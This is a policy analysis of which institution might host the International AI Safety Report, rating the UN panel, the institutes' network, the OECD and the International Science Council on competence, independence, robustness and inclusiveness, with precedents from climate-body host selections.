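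Independence comes close to a strong rating. The UN doesn't review or approve the findings, and the Panel was willing to draw serious warnings from an incident involving a leading AI company. But the Panel hasn't yet published anything that seriously embarrasses a major donor or the UN. Its preliminary report also assumes that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this kind, and suggests that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres proposed, may help poorer countries. Both claims may be right, but they are odd for a panel that says it is independent of the UN and doesn't recommend policies. Gill's position is also awkward, because he coordinates the Panel's secretariat while publicly promoting the Secretary-General's plan for a risk framework.

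The robustness rating reflects one strength and several weaknesses. The Assembly can decide by majority, so the United States couldn't block the appointments, as it might have done in an organisation that works by consensus. But the Panel depends on a few voluntary donors, and the Assembly could change or end its mandate within two years. Guterres, the Panel's most prominent supporter, steps down at the end of December, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, and his successor may have other priorities.

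The UN does best on global inclusiveness. The Panel's members come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa. These figures count members by nationality, while this comparison counts the AI report's writers by workplace, so they overstate the difference between the two. Adji Bousso Dieng, listed for Senegal, teaches at Princeton, and Hoda Heidari, listed for Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon. Still, every government had a vote on the members, and both of the leading AI countries have experts on the Panel. The American government's opposition is a serious gap, but that government has also declined to back the AI report under its present host, so the report wouldn't lose a current supporter by moving to the UN.

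Based on these ratings, the UN would be better as an emergency host than as a first choice. If Britain stopped supporting the AI report before another organisation was ready, the Panel could publish an edition as one of its thematic briefs, which the resolution already allows. The existing writers could advise informally, and Mila's staff could help edit it if someone paid them. The result would probably be shorter and less technical, but governments would still have a report that year.

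## The institutes' network, the OECD, the International Science Council and other candidates

In August 2024 Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts and rated each one on every criterion.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
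| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The ratings compare the candidates with one another, not with a fixed standard. As of late 2026, one of the twelve ratings is clearly out of date. The paper rated the network Strong on robustness, which should now be Mixed. It didn't rate the UK's AI Security Institute, the present host, separately from the network. The institute would probably get Strong on competence and Mixed on the other three criteria.

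### The institutes' network since 2024

The network was only a plan when Pouget and colleagues rated it. Ten countries and the EU had promised to create AI safety institutes and to cooperate, but nobody knew whether the network would have a secretariat, which could have collected money from the members and taken over the UK's role. Pouget and colleagues therefore rated its competence Uncertain, even though the British and American institutes had already hired very good technical staff. They rated its independence Mixed because governments had created the institutes to monitor AI companies but also controlled their funding. Robustness was Strong because a small membership with a technical focus seemed unlikely to quarrel badly. Inclusiveness was Weak because the members were few and mostly rich.

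The network began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. All ten were still members in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Many people would not have predicted this after the change of American government.

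The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has narrowed its purpose since it was founded. In its founding mission statement, it hoped to encourage a common approach to AI safety that would let countries "at all stages of development" share the benefits of AI. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network now works mostly on how to test AI systems reliably. The AI report depends on good tests, but it also covers subjects such as AI's effects on jobs, which testing specialists have no particular reason to know about.

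The network finished its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026, twenty months after the network started. The guidance explains how to choose tests that suit their purpose, make results comparable, draw out a model's full capabilities, and keep the right records. It builds on earlier American guidance. Three members also published their own articles: Singapore's institute on testing whole AI systems instead of the model alone, Canada's on what evaluators should disclose, and France's on what to do first when time and money are short.

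So the institutes can divide up work and agree on a technical text. But in the same twenty months the AI report's team published two full editions and two updates. The network hasn't yet shown that it could meet that kind of schedule.

A more basic problem is that the network's public announcements mention a coordinator but no joint budget, staff or legal status. Without these, it can't employ an editor or sign a contract with a writer, so moving the report to the network would probably mean that the UK institute kept running it while other members sent money or people. Shared funding would still make the report less dependent on the UK. If the UK paid 40% of the cost and six other members paid 10% each, the sum of squared funding shares would fall from about 1 to 0.22, equivalent to having between four and five equal funders.

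Pouget and colleagues also worried that the report might take staff away from the institutes' other work. That worry has grown because the institutes now have many more models to test and several serious incidents to study.

### The UK institute as the present host

The UK institute's technical expertise is hard to match. In an open letter to business leaders about cyber threats, the UK government wrote that the institute had found Anthropic's Mythos model substantially more capable of cyberattacks than any other model it had tested. The institute also estimated that capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. The report's secretariat can consult the people who ran these tests.

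The institute's focus has changed since it took on the report. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), said the new name better described what the staff had always done. They would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and work closely with defence scientists and the national security community. The statement added that deciding "what counts as bias and discrimination" was not central to their job.

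A year later, the second edition of the report dropped bias, among other subjects. There is no evidence that the institute asked for this, but the chair's choice happened to match the host's new remit, which is awkward for both. A host with a broader remit would raise less suspicion.

Kyle also promised to share the institute's research "with our allies" and called on the democratic world to keep its lead in AI. Any government may say such things, but they are harder to reconcile with hosting a report that needs Chinese scientists and a Chinese government nominee. It is slightly surprising that China still nominates an adviser.

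The institute answers to British ministers and MPs, and no other government has a formal way to hold it to account. Even the MPs have had some trouble, and in September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### Does Washington have to clear new models first?

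The UK institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. In September 2026 several outlets reported that the American government had begun to restrict this testing, which would affect the present host's competence and independence. The evidence for the restriction is good but mostly second-hand.

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the UK institute. De Zoete confirmed this in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, and wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). According to ITPro, it was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

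Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's summary of the story, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An unnamed senior official explained that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

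A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House didn't immediately reply. The request doesn't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell how long the American review was supposed to take or whether a company could refuse.

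The official's explanation is also hard to reconcile with de Zoete's letter. De Zoete told the MPs that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, also in September. American officials may have finished with Astra by then, or the policy may have been newer and looser than the official suggested.

The restriction didn't last long. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he didn't name them all, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the change as reversing a policy that had required White House approval first. Asked by a reporter whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone who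 relies on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The claim that Washington must clear new models before British testing seems to have been true for a few weeks in September 2026, but not by the end of October. It could become true again at any time, because no published agreement prevents it.

The direct harm to the AI report was probably small. Its writers work from published evidence, and most of what the institute learns from an unreleased model is confidential anyway. A longer interruption would gradually weaken the technical staff's ability to judge new claims.

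Britain needs American goodwill to keep its access, and it also hosts a report that sometimes criticises American companies. This does affect independence, though it worries me less than it might worry a foreign government.

There is no sign that anyone has softened a finding for this reason. But Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and the institute as central to that role, so the government has much to lose from a quarrel with Washington. A host without privileged access would have no such interest to protect.

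### The American institute and the network's robustness

The American member of the network has changed more than any other. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this change as a turn away from "safety". The center was renamed again in 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

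The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns left within a week of his appointment, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. By November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said anonymously that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Their claim is hard to check, and some people think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's.

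These events are the main reason to lower the network's robustness rating. Pouget and colleagues expected a small technical group to avoid dramatic disagreements, and the members haven't fallen out publicly. But an American office has tried to limit what the British institute can test, and the American institute has lost much of its public role. If the network hosted the report and gave each member a say over it, the White House could influence the report through the American institute, which answers to it. If the American institute stayed out, the network would lose its official link to the country with most of the leading developers.

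The rating shouldn't fall to Weak, because the network has kept all its members through a name change and a change of government in Washington. It would be a sturdier host if members could contribute to the report but not veto it.

### China and the institutes

In 2024 Pouget and colleagues didn't know whether China would create an AI safety institute, or how the network would receive one. Around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, China launched its version, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It links several existing organisations rather than being a single government laboratory. Two of them, Tsinghua University and Concordia AI, already supply contributors to the AI report.

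The association was not a member of the network in July 2026. Admitting it would be difficult while governments treat AI testing as a matter of national security. According to NDTV, the American centre has published assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro but revealed little about how it evaluates them. Chinese scientists might reasonably ask to see the methods before joining a body that relied on the results.

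If the network hosted the report, it could still invite the association to nominate reviewers and writers without making it a member. That would maintain current Chinese participation but probably not increase it. The network's rating on inclusiveness therefore stays Weak. The UK institute does somewhat better because 29 governments, including China's, already nominate advisers to its report.

### The OECD's record

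The OECD, based in Paris, collects statistics and advises governments on economic and social policy. It was the only candidate rated Strong for competence. Pouget and colleagues pointed to its long record of yearly technical reports, such as the *Economic Outlook*, and to its work on AI, which includes an influential set of principles and an observatory that tracks how governments apply them. The OECD also has experience of sharing a report with the UN, as it writes the yearly *Agricultural Outlook* with the Food and Agriculture Organization.

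The OECD's contacts with AI companies have improved since 2024, when it was still piloting a system for companies to report on how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, a product of the Hiroshima process. The system opened in February 2025. The first reports came from twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese ones.

Through the system, the OECD deals regularly with companies that the report's writers need to reach. But companies describe their practices in their own words, and the OECD doesn't verify the answers. A company can explain at length how it tests for dangerous capabilities without giving any results. The OECD also has no laboratory for testing advanced models, so it would have to hire technical staff or borrow them from an institute. A rating of "strong" is still fair compared with the other two candidates,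 because neither has a similar record of producing regular reports.

An article on the OECD's AI website, *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, presents the idea of a slower UN report alongside a faster scientific one. This at least suggests that people around the organisation know about the idea, though its members would have to want the OECD to act as host.

### What the OECD's consensus rule covers

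Pouget and colleagues rated the OECD Mixed on independence because its decisions ultimately need the consensus of 38 governments. This could be a serious obstacle to an honest report, but it affects some OECD texts more than others. The *Economic Outlook* is published under the secretary-general's responsibility, so a government can object to a forecast but can't remove it. For the OECD's surveys of individual economies, a committee of member governments discusses each draft, and the country under review can argue for changes before the committee adopts it.

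The AI report would need to be in the first category. Preferably, it would be even more independent of governments, with the chair rather than the secretary-general responsible for the text. Otherwise, a host with a good reputation for independent analysis could end up negotiating the report's wording in committee.

Governments can also put informal pressure on a report. The International Energy Agency, an autonomous body within the OECD framework, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. In July 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the United States would either reform the agency or leave it. He objected to its forecasts that oil demand would soon peak. That November, the agency brought back a scenario it had dropped several years earlier, in which oil and gas demand keeps growing until 2050.

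The agency may have had good analytical reasons for the change, since several countries had weakened their climate policies, but readers can't tell how much the threat mattered. An AI report whose risk estimates changed after a similar threat would face the same doubts. Its writers could reduce them by publishing the reasons for any change in method before they publish the results.

### Whether the OECD would survive a dispute

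On robustness, the OECD's wider membership gives it more funders than the network has, but also more governments that could disagree. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues already saw differences among OECD members over advanced AI. These differences are clearer now, with the EU regulating AI companies and the American government rejecting global rules.

The United States pays a little under a fifth of the OECD's core budget, not much less than the share UNESCO lost in 2011. In January 2025 President Trump declared that an OECD agreement on taxing multinational companies had no force in the United States. His government stayed in the OECD and later won American companies an exemption from part of the agreement. So the OECD can survive a dispute with its largest funder, though it may have to make concessions.

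The OECD could limit the damage by using a kind of programme it already runs, in which only interested countries take part and pay. If fifteen countries joined an AI report programme, the other 23 members wouldn't need to agree on its budget every year. All the members would probably have to approve the programme at the start, and that might be the hardest part. A Mixed rating still seems right.

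### China's absence from the OECD

China isn't a member of the OECD, although it has "Key Partner" status, as do Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. The OECD has merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, which brought in six non-members: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The resulting group of 44 countries is an improvement for a report on AI, mostly because of India, but it did not include China, Indonesia, Kenya or Nigeria, which all nominate advisers to the present report.

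The Mixed rating for inclusiveness was therefore rather generous. Pouget and colleagues thought it unlikely that China could join an OECD report as an equal partner, so the OECD would fail their minimum for this criterion if it were strictly applied. The OECD passes only if Chinese scientists can take part on equal terms without their government joining the organisation.

The OECD's tests of 15-year-olds, known as PISA, show the promise and limits of this approach. More than 80 countries and economies have taken part in recent rounds, many of them outside the OECD. China took part through selected places, first Shanghai and later a group of four provinces and cities that included Beijing. Their students scored very well, but critics pointed out that these places were much richer than the rest of the country.

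An AI report could run into a similar problem. China might let a few chosen universities contribute, and their evidence might reflect what the government was happy for others to see. That would be better than no Chinese contribution, as long as the chair chose the Chinese writers and those writers could also use evidence from outside those universities.

### The International Science Council

Two older councils, one for the natural sciences and one for the social sciences, merged in 2018 to form the International Science Council. Its members are national academies, research councils and international unions for particular disciplines, rather than governments. The US National Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology both belong. An academy in Taipei also belongs, under a formula that a predecessor council worked out in the early 1980s, whereas few intergovernmental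 bodies have members from both mainland China and Taiwan.

This membership explains its Strong rating for inclusiveness. Pouget and colleagues also rated it Strong on independence, because it is the only one of the three that governments don't run. They were less sure about its competence, because they doubted its funding and its bargaining power with companies, and because it had only recently expanded its work on AI.

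The International Science Council has published a framework to help policymakers think through the effects of new digital technologies, and a series of case studies on how countries are preparing their research systems for AI. Both are useful to a science ministry, but neither required anyone to judge whether a new model could help somebody build a weapon, so they don't settle whether the council would be a suitable host.

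The International Science Council's predecessor had more relevant experience. In the mid-1980s, one of its committees organised a study of how a nuclear war would affect the climate and food supplies. About 300 scientists from some 30 countries took part, including Americans and Soviets, when relations between their governments were bad. The study concluded that more people could die from hunger than from the explosions. It shows that a scientific organisation can bring rivals together on a subject of military importance. But the scientists worked from physics and published data, while much of the important evidence on advanced AI belongs to companies.

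A second case from the same years is less encouraging. In 1985 two UN bodies and the council's predecessor sponsored a conference on greenhouse gases and set up a small advisory group of scientists to keep the subject under review. The group had little money and no formal tie to governments. Several governments, including that of the United States, wanted more control over such a politically important question. In 1988 the two UN bodies created the IPCC, with governments as its members, and the advisory group soon faded away. A scientist-led AI report at the council could similarly lose its audience to the UN Panel, though the Panel's members, unlike the IPCC's, don't answer to governments.

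### The council's money and its members' governments

The International Science Council runs on a few million euros a year. Members' dues and a grant from the French government pay for much of its basic work, while outside funders support particular projects. The AI report would add substantially to that budget. Fourteen staff, at an illustrative average of 100,000 euros each, would cost 1.4 million euros a year, not counting writers, travel or translation. One donor could easily supply most of that money, and the report would then depend more on the donor than on the council.

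That is why Pouget and colleagues rated the council's robustness as only "Mixed", and the reason still holds. A range of funders would help if they pledged money for several years.

The council's main advantage, however, is that its members are academies rather than governments, and this has become more valuable since 2024. In January 2026 the American government announced its withdrawal from 66 international organisations, which showed that a body with governments as members can lose the United States by one signature. An academy doesn't leave the council just because its government has left the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Many American scientists have stayed involved in the IPCC without their government's help, which suggests that scientific ties can survive a government's withdrawal.

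Academies aren't completely safe from political pressure, because they often rely on public money. The US National Academies cut their staff in 2025 after federal agencies cancelled contracts. In China, the state and the Communist Party supervise the leading scientific organisations. An academy under pressure might nominate only uncontroversial candidates, or none. The Strong rating for independence therefore fits the council better than it fits some of its members. The chair of an AI report should be free to appoint scientists whom no academy has nominated.

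### The Antarctic committee as a model

The International Science Council might be able to host a report without relying on successive project grants by following the model of the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research. The council's predecessor set up the committee in 1958, and it is still affiliated with the council but has its own members, rules and income.

According to Pouget and colleagues, delegates from the organisation's 46 member countries meet every two years to discuss the scientific agenda and elect an executive committee of scientists to manage it between meetings. Standing committees cover the main fields, a national committee in each country coordinates the work there, and governments don't negotiate the findings.

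The committee has also produced something quite close to the AI report. In 2009 it published a long assessment of climate change in Antarctica, and it has since sent regular, shorter updates to the countries that meet under the Antarctic Treaty. China, Russia and the United States have all been members throughout this work.

In rough outline, the council would follow this model by creating a committee on advanced AI, which academies or research councils would join as dues-paying members. Their delegates would elect a small executive, which would appoint the chair, hire the secretariat and approve the budget. The chair would choose the writers and have the final say over the text. With 46 members, the hypothetical salary bill of 1.4 million euros would come to about 30,000 euros each. Most large academies could probably afford that, and members from poorer countries could pay less.

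This is harder for AI than for Antarctic research. Antarctic researchers work where nobody has a large industry to protect, and they have a strong practical reason to share ships and stations. AI developers are competitors, and some of their governments see one another as threats. The committee's office is also small, and a structure that meets every two years can't oversee an annual report, so the elected executive would need the power to approve a budget and replace a chair between meetings.

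Pouget and colleagues add that this structure can adapt quickly but may leave governments less committed to the results. That tradeoff seems acceptable for a report meant to give early warnings, especially if governments can still nominate reviewers. The committee's model makes the council a stronger candidate than its 2024 ratings suggest, but only if enough members agree to pay before the report moves.

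### A scientific conference

Bommasani argued that the NeurIPS conference should organise scientific agreement on AI policy because other institutions produce and summarise evidence, but none helps AI researchers establish what they agree on. He recommended small pilots that draw on the IPCC's experience, and answered the likely objections that AI researchers disagree too much to reach a consensus and that policy is not the conference's business.

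He wasn't proposing NeurIPS as the AI report's host, and it wouldn't be a good one. Researchers volunteer for most of the reviewing and organising, so the conference has few staff who could chase governments for nominations or edit a long report. It also depends on industry money and, as an American organisation, would have to follow US sanctions.

NeurIPS could still be a very useful partner, because it has access to more AI experts than any government institute, including many from China. Each year, the report's writers could bring a few disputed findings to the conference, such as whether tests can detect a model that hides its abilities, and ask a balanced group of specialists how far they agree. A small trial would cost little, since the institutes' network already held its December 2025 meeting alongside the conference.

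### A university or a foundation

A university could take over the report faster than most international organisations, because it already has lawyers, a payroll and researchers. The *Lancet* Countdown, a yearly assessment of climate change and health, shows that this can work. University College London has housed it for years, and Wellcome, a charitable foundation, has funded it. More than a hundred researchers from many countries contribute, and it is quite similar to the AI report in size and frequency.

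A report hosted by a university would have a different standing with governments, since they wouldn't nominate anyone to it or have any duty to respond. The university would also be exposed to its own government. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research funding for Harvard after the university rejected a list of demands. A judge later ruled the freeze unlawful, but a small report based at Harvard might not have survived until the ruling.

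Mila, in Montreal, is the obvious university-based candidate, because five of the secretariat's fourteen staff already work there. The chair's office, also in Montreal, issued the press release for the second edition of the International AI Safety Report (2026). Moving the remaining work to Mila would be simple. But Bengio, who as chair has the final say over the text, founded Mila and is still its scientific adviser. If Mila became the host, the report should have a chair from somewhere else.

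Foundations are better suited to funding the report than to housing it. They seldom employ people who can organise government review rounds, and governments outside Europe and North America may see no reason why a private donor's staff should run an international assessment.

### China's proposed AI organisation

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China has promoted the idea mainly as a way to share technology, build skills in developing countries and coordinate rules.

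Such an organisation's strengths as a host would be almost the opposite of the OECD's. It could attract the Chinese government and many developing countries, and might get data from Chinese companies that have never reviewed the report, but the American government would be unlikely to join. The title of a Brookings briefing for a July 2026 dialogue, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), reflects this difficulty.

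The organisation's independence would depend on its charter and on who paid for it. If China provided the building, the secretariat and most of the money, funding would be as concentrated as it is today with Britain, but the main funder would be a government that controls what its own scientists can publish on sensitive subjects. A good test of independence would be whether the rules let foreign writers criticise a Chinese company's model without asking permission.

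The organisation could contribute to the report without hosting it. It could translate drafts into Chinese, collect records of incidents from countries that have few dealings with Western institutes, and arrange for Chinese companies to comment. The report's writers would have to vet this material as carefully as any other, and the organisation wouldn't need a say over the conclusions.

### A new body

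If no existing organisation fits, governments and academies could create one instead of trying to change an older organisation's practices. They could give it a technical staff, a chair with clear powers, a voting rule without vetoes and equal access for American and Chinese scientists.

The main objection to a new treaty organisation is the time it would take to set up. Governments began formal consultations about what became IPBES, the biodiversity panel, in 2005 and didn't establish it until 2012. A similar panel on chemicals, waste and pollution took a little over three years, from a UN decision in March 2022 to its creation in June 2025. The UN Panel on AI was quicker, but almost a year and a half still passed between the agreement to create it and the appointment of its members. The AI report would probably miss at least two yearly editions while a treaty organisation was being set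 up, unless someone else ran it in the meantime.

A non-profit association under national law would be much quicker to set up. A few academies and universities could register one within months, and governments could fund it without becoming members. Switzerland, the Netherlands and Singapore all have experience with such organisations. But the association would have no immunity from lawsuits by companies, no reserves and no history, and new organisations are more likely to fail than old ones.

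The risk would be smaller if the new association started inside an older organisation. The International Science Council could house it for its first few years, several institutes could lend it technical staff, and the UK could guarantee to resume the secretariat if the association failed. The association could become independent once it had published two or three editions on time and had enough money in reserve to pay for another.

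## How to make the choice: precedents, scoring and hosting agreements

Every candidate has at least one serious weakness, so governments need a way to compare them. UN climate conferences have chosen hosts for two programmes, the Climate Technology Centre and the Santiago network, and published how they did it. Both programmes arrange technical help for developing countries rather than assess science, so their selection criteria barely cover the independence of findings. Governments can still learn from the procedures and the mistakes made in them.

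### Weighted scores at the Climate Technology Centre

The Climate Technology Centre answers developing countries' requests for advice on technology for cutting emissions or coping with a warmer climate. In December 2011, before anyone had applied, governments agreed on the criteria for choosing its host, the weights and the scoring method. Nine bids followed, from the Global Environment Facility, the Norwegian certification company Det Norske Veritas, public institutes in Costa Rica, India, Indonesia and Iran, smaller bodies in China and Germany, and a group of 13 organisations led by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

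According to UNFCCC's *Report on the evaluation of proposals for hosting the Climate Technology Centre* (2012), six people judged the bids, three from developed countries and three from developing ones. Working alone, each judge rated every bid from 0 to 5 on 30 criteria before comparing ratings with the others. To qualify, a bid had to earn 60% of all the points and at least half the points in every category. One bid was incomplete, and only three of the other eight qualified. The fourth-placed bid got 47 points out of 100.

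| Category | Maximum (weight) | UNEP's group | Global Environment Facility | Det Norske Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capabilities | 20 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 15.3 |
| Technical approach | 20 | 16.1 | 14.7 | 14.0 |
| Governance and management | 13 | 10.7 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Plan for running the centre | 15 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Past performance | 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Budget | 10 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 6.1 |
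| Answers to sample tasks | 12 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Total | 100 | 81.3 | 77.2 | 71.2 |

The weights made little difference. If all seven categories had counted equally, the totals would have been about 80, 77 and 70, in the same order. Anyone who scores hosts for the AI report should run this check before announcing a winner, because a ranking that depends on small differences in the weights isn't very reliable.

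The method's measure of value for money failed. Governments had told the judges to divide each bid's points by its proposed budget, but the call for bids hadn't made clear how much work to expect, so bidders budgeted for different amounts of work. The budget of UNEP's group rose from $10 million in the first year to $30 million in the fifth, so its ratio ranged from 8.1 to 2.7 depending on the year. Det Norske Veritas budgeted for only one year and had a ratio of 7.1. The judges calculated the ratios but decided not to use them in the ranking. A call for hosts for the AI report could avoid this problem by specifying the output, for example one full edition and two updates a year, with summaries in six languages.

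Governments ranked UNEP's group first in May 2012, and the climate secretariat then negotiated terms with UNEP (IISD, 2012). The secretariat was allowed to turn to the second and third bidders if needed, which presumably helped it negotiate. Governments approved the host and the agreement that December, a year after setting the criteria.

### The same contest in 2026

UNEP kept the role for over a decade. In 2021 governments agreed to "exceptionally renew" its hosting agreement for five more years, according to CTCN's *COP 26 renews hosting of the Technology Mechanism’s Climate Technology Centre* (2022). They opened the role to competition again for the period from 2027.

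This time 22 organisations applied, but 16 left out information the call required. Governments hadn't set weights, so the ten judges treated all 19 criteria as equal and marked each one as met or not met. According to UNFCCC's *Evaluation of proposals for hosting the Climate Technology Centre* (2026), a bid made the shortlist only if it scored at least 80% in each of four categories. The African Centre for Technology Studies reached 80% in three categories but not in governance. That left UNEP and a joint bid from two other UN bodies, the industrial development organisation (UNIDO) and the Office for Project Services (UNOPS).

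UNEP and UNIDO co-led the 2012 bid, and the judges worried that it wasn't clear which of the two would be in charge. Any group that offers to host the AI report together is likely to have the same problem.

The 80% rule is less strict than it looks. Some categories had as many as eight criteria, and the judges seem to have averaged them. If so, a bid that fully met seven criteria and scored zero on the eighth would get 87.5% and pass. Any essential criterion therefore needs its own minimum score.

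As the incumbent, UNEP also had an advantage. The judges credited it with systems that already handled about 130 projects at once, and found "limited evidence" that the rival bid could respond as well in a comparable setting. This was fair, but no other organisation had ever officially hosted the centre. Six of the ten judges also came from the centre's advisory board, so they knew UNEP's work well. In November 2026 governments chose UNEP again, for an initial five years, according to Libnanews' *COP31*.

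The UK's AI Security Institute would have the same advantage in a contest for the AI report. If a challenger produced a trial update, the judges could compare it with the institute's record.

### The Santiago network's host and its city

The Santiago network connects developing countries with experts on loss and damage, meaning the harm that climate change does despite efforts to limit it. In November 2022, governments set the criteria for choosing its host. The criteria fell into four groups: technical capability, governance, financial management, and the plan for running the network. They had no weights or scores.

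Only two bids arrived, one from the Caribbean Development Bank and the other from UNOPS and the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR). The eight judges, again split evenly between developed and developing countries, described each bid's strengths and weaknesses in words. According to UNFCCC's *Hosting of the Santiago network secretariat* (2023), the judges had reservations about the bank's plan and about its technical capability, mainly because it works in one region. They also had reservations about the UN bid's financial management. They concluded that both bids satisfied the criteria and passed both on to governments.

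The judges left the difficult choice between the bids to governments, which considered them in June 2023 and were still considering them at the next session. Governments agreed on the UN bid by consensus at the climate conference in Dubai at the end of the year, and UNDRR (2023) welcomed the decision. They didn't have to explain their choice, but one reason may be that only one bidder had offices around the world, according to the published assessment.

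The new hosts did use scores to decide where to put the head office. UNOPS and UNDRR's *Santiago Network Secretariat* (2024) started with all 193 UN member states and applied three minimum requirements. Staff had to be able to bring their families, working hours had to overlap with those of the eastern United States, central Europe and western Indonesia, and UNDRR had to have a suitable office there. Only five cities were left, all in Europe or East Africa, so the minimum requirements affected the outcome far more than the scoring that followed.

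UNOPS and UNDRR then gave 40% of the weight to efficiency, 40% to cost and 20% to other factors, such as being near related organisations. They recommended Nairobi, which scored 4.10 out of 5, ahead of Bonn (3.85), Geneva and Brussels (3.75 each) and Addis Ababa (3.25). The network's advisory board met in Geneva in March 2024 and chose Geneva instead, as UNDRR's *Reduction of global loss and damage is a step closer* announced. PINA pointed out that a recent survey had ranked Geneva the third most expensive city in the world and Nairobi the 141st.

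The scoring had two weaknesses that made it easy to reject. The first was that the result depended on the weights. If efficiency had counted for 50% and cost for 30%, Nairobi, Bonn and Geneva would have finished within about a tenth of a point of each other. The published scores are rounded, so they don't show which would have won.

The other weakness was that the cost comparison left out contributions from host governments. Switzerland had offered an extra million francs, a rent subsidy and money for furniture and equipment if the office came to Geneva. It isn't clear how much this offer influenced the board, but its members could hardly have ignored it. A scoring system for the AI report should include everything the people making the decision will care about, even factors that are awkward to write down. Otherwise they will bring in the missing factors afterwards, when nobody can check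 how much they counted.

### Voting on a city

IPBES, the biodiversity panel, chose the seat of its secretariat by vote. France, Germany, India, Kenya and South Korea each offered a city in 2012. Their offers covered matters such as office space and financial support, but no judges weighted or scored them. Delegates voted in several rounds at a meeting in Panama City that April, and Bonn beat Nairobi in the final round.

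A vote is quick and produces a winner even when governments disagree. But the result comes without reasons, and delegates may vote for an ally or in return for a favour. The best approach for the AI report is probably to have judges decide which candidates are good enough and then let governments choose among them, with a vote if they haven't reached consensus by a fixed date.

IPBES also decided its location and its administration separately. Germany provided the seat, but governments asked UNEP to administer the secretariat. Hosting of the AI report could be split in a similar way, with editors staying at Mila in Montreal while an organisation elsewhere handled contracts and money.

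Unlike these programmes, the AI report has no governing conference that can appoint judges. The 29 countries that nominate its advisers are the obvious group to appoint them, perhaps with a few science academies. Britain should stay out of the judging if its institute is a candidate, and so should the chair if Mila is one. The judges of the 2012 contest agreed to keep their names secret while it was under way, to protect their neutrality. The 2026 judges listed their names in their report and signed declarations that they had no conflict of interest. Publishing the names is the better practice for the AI report, because its critics will look for bias.

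### Scoring the 2024 ratings

Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates in words and didn't add up the ratings. Turning the words into numbers shows how much a total would depend on arbitrary choices. For illustration only, Weak counts as 1, Mixed as 2 and Strong as 3. They rated two candidates Uncertain on competence, so that rating becomes *u*, which could be 1, 2 or 3.

The OECD scores 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9. The International Science Council scores *u* + 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 + *u*, and the network of AI safety institutes scores *u* + 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 + *u*.

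| Method | Institutes' network | OECD | International Science Council | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, with equal weights | 6 + *u* | 9 | 8 + *u* | OECD and Council tie if *u* = 1; Council if *u* is 2 or 3 |
| Add, with competence counted twice | 6 + 2*u* | 12 | 8 + 2*u* | OECD if *u* = 1 (12 to 10); tie if *u* = 2; Council if *u* = 3 |
| Multiply | 6*u* | 24 | 18*u* | OECD if *u* = 1; Council if *u* is 2 or 3 |

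Whichever method a government prefers, the choice between the OECD and the Council depends on the one unknown rating, the Council's ability to run the report. Finding out whether it can do so would therefore be more useful than negotiating over weights.

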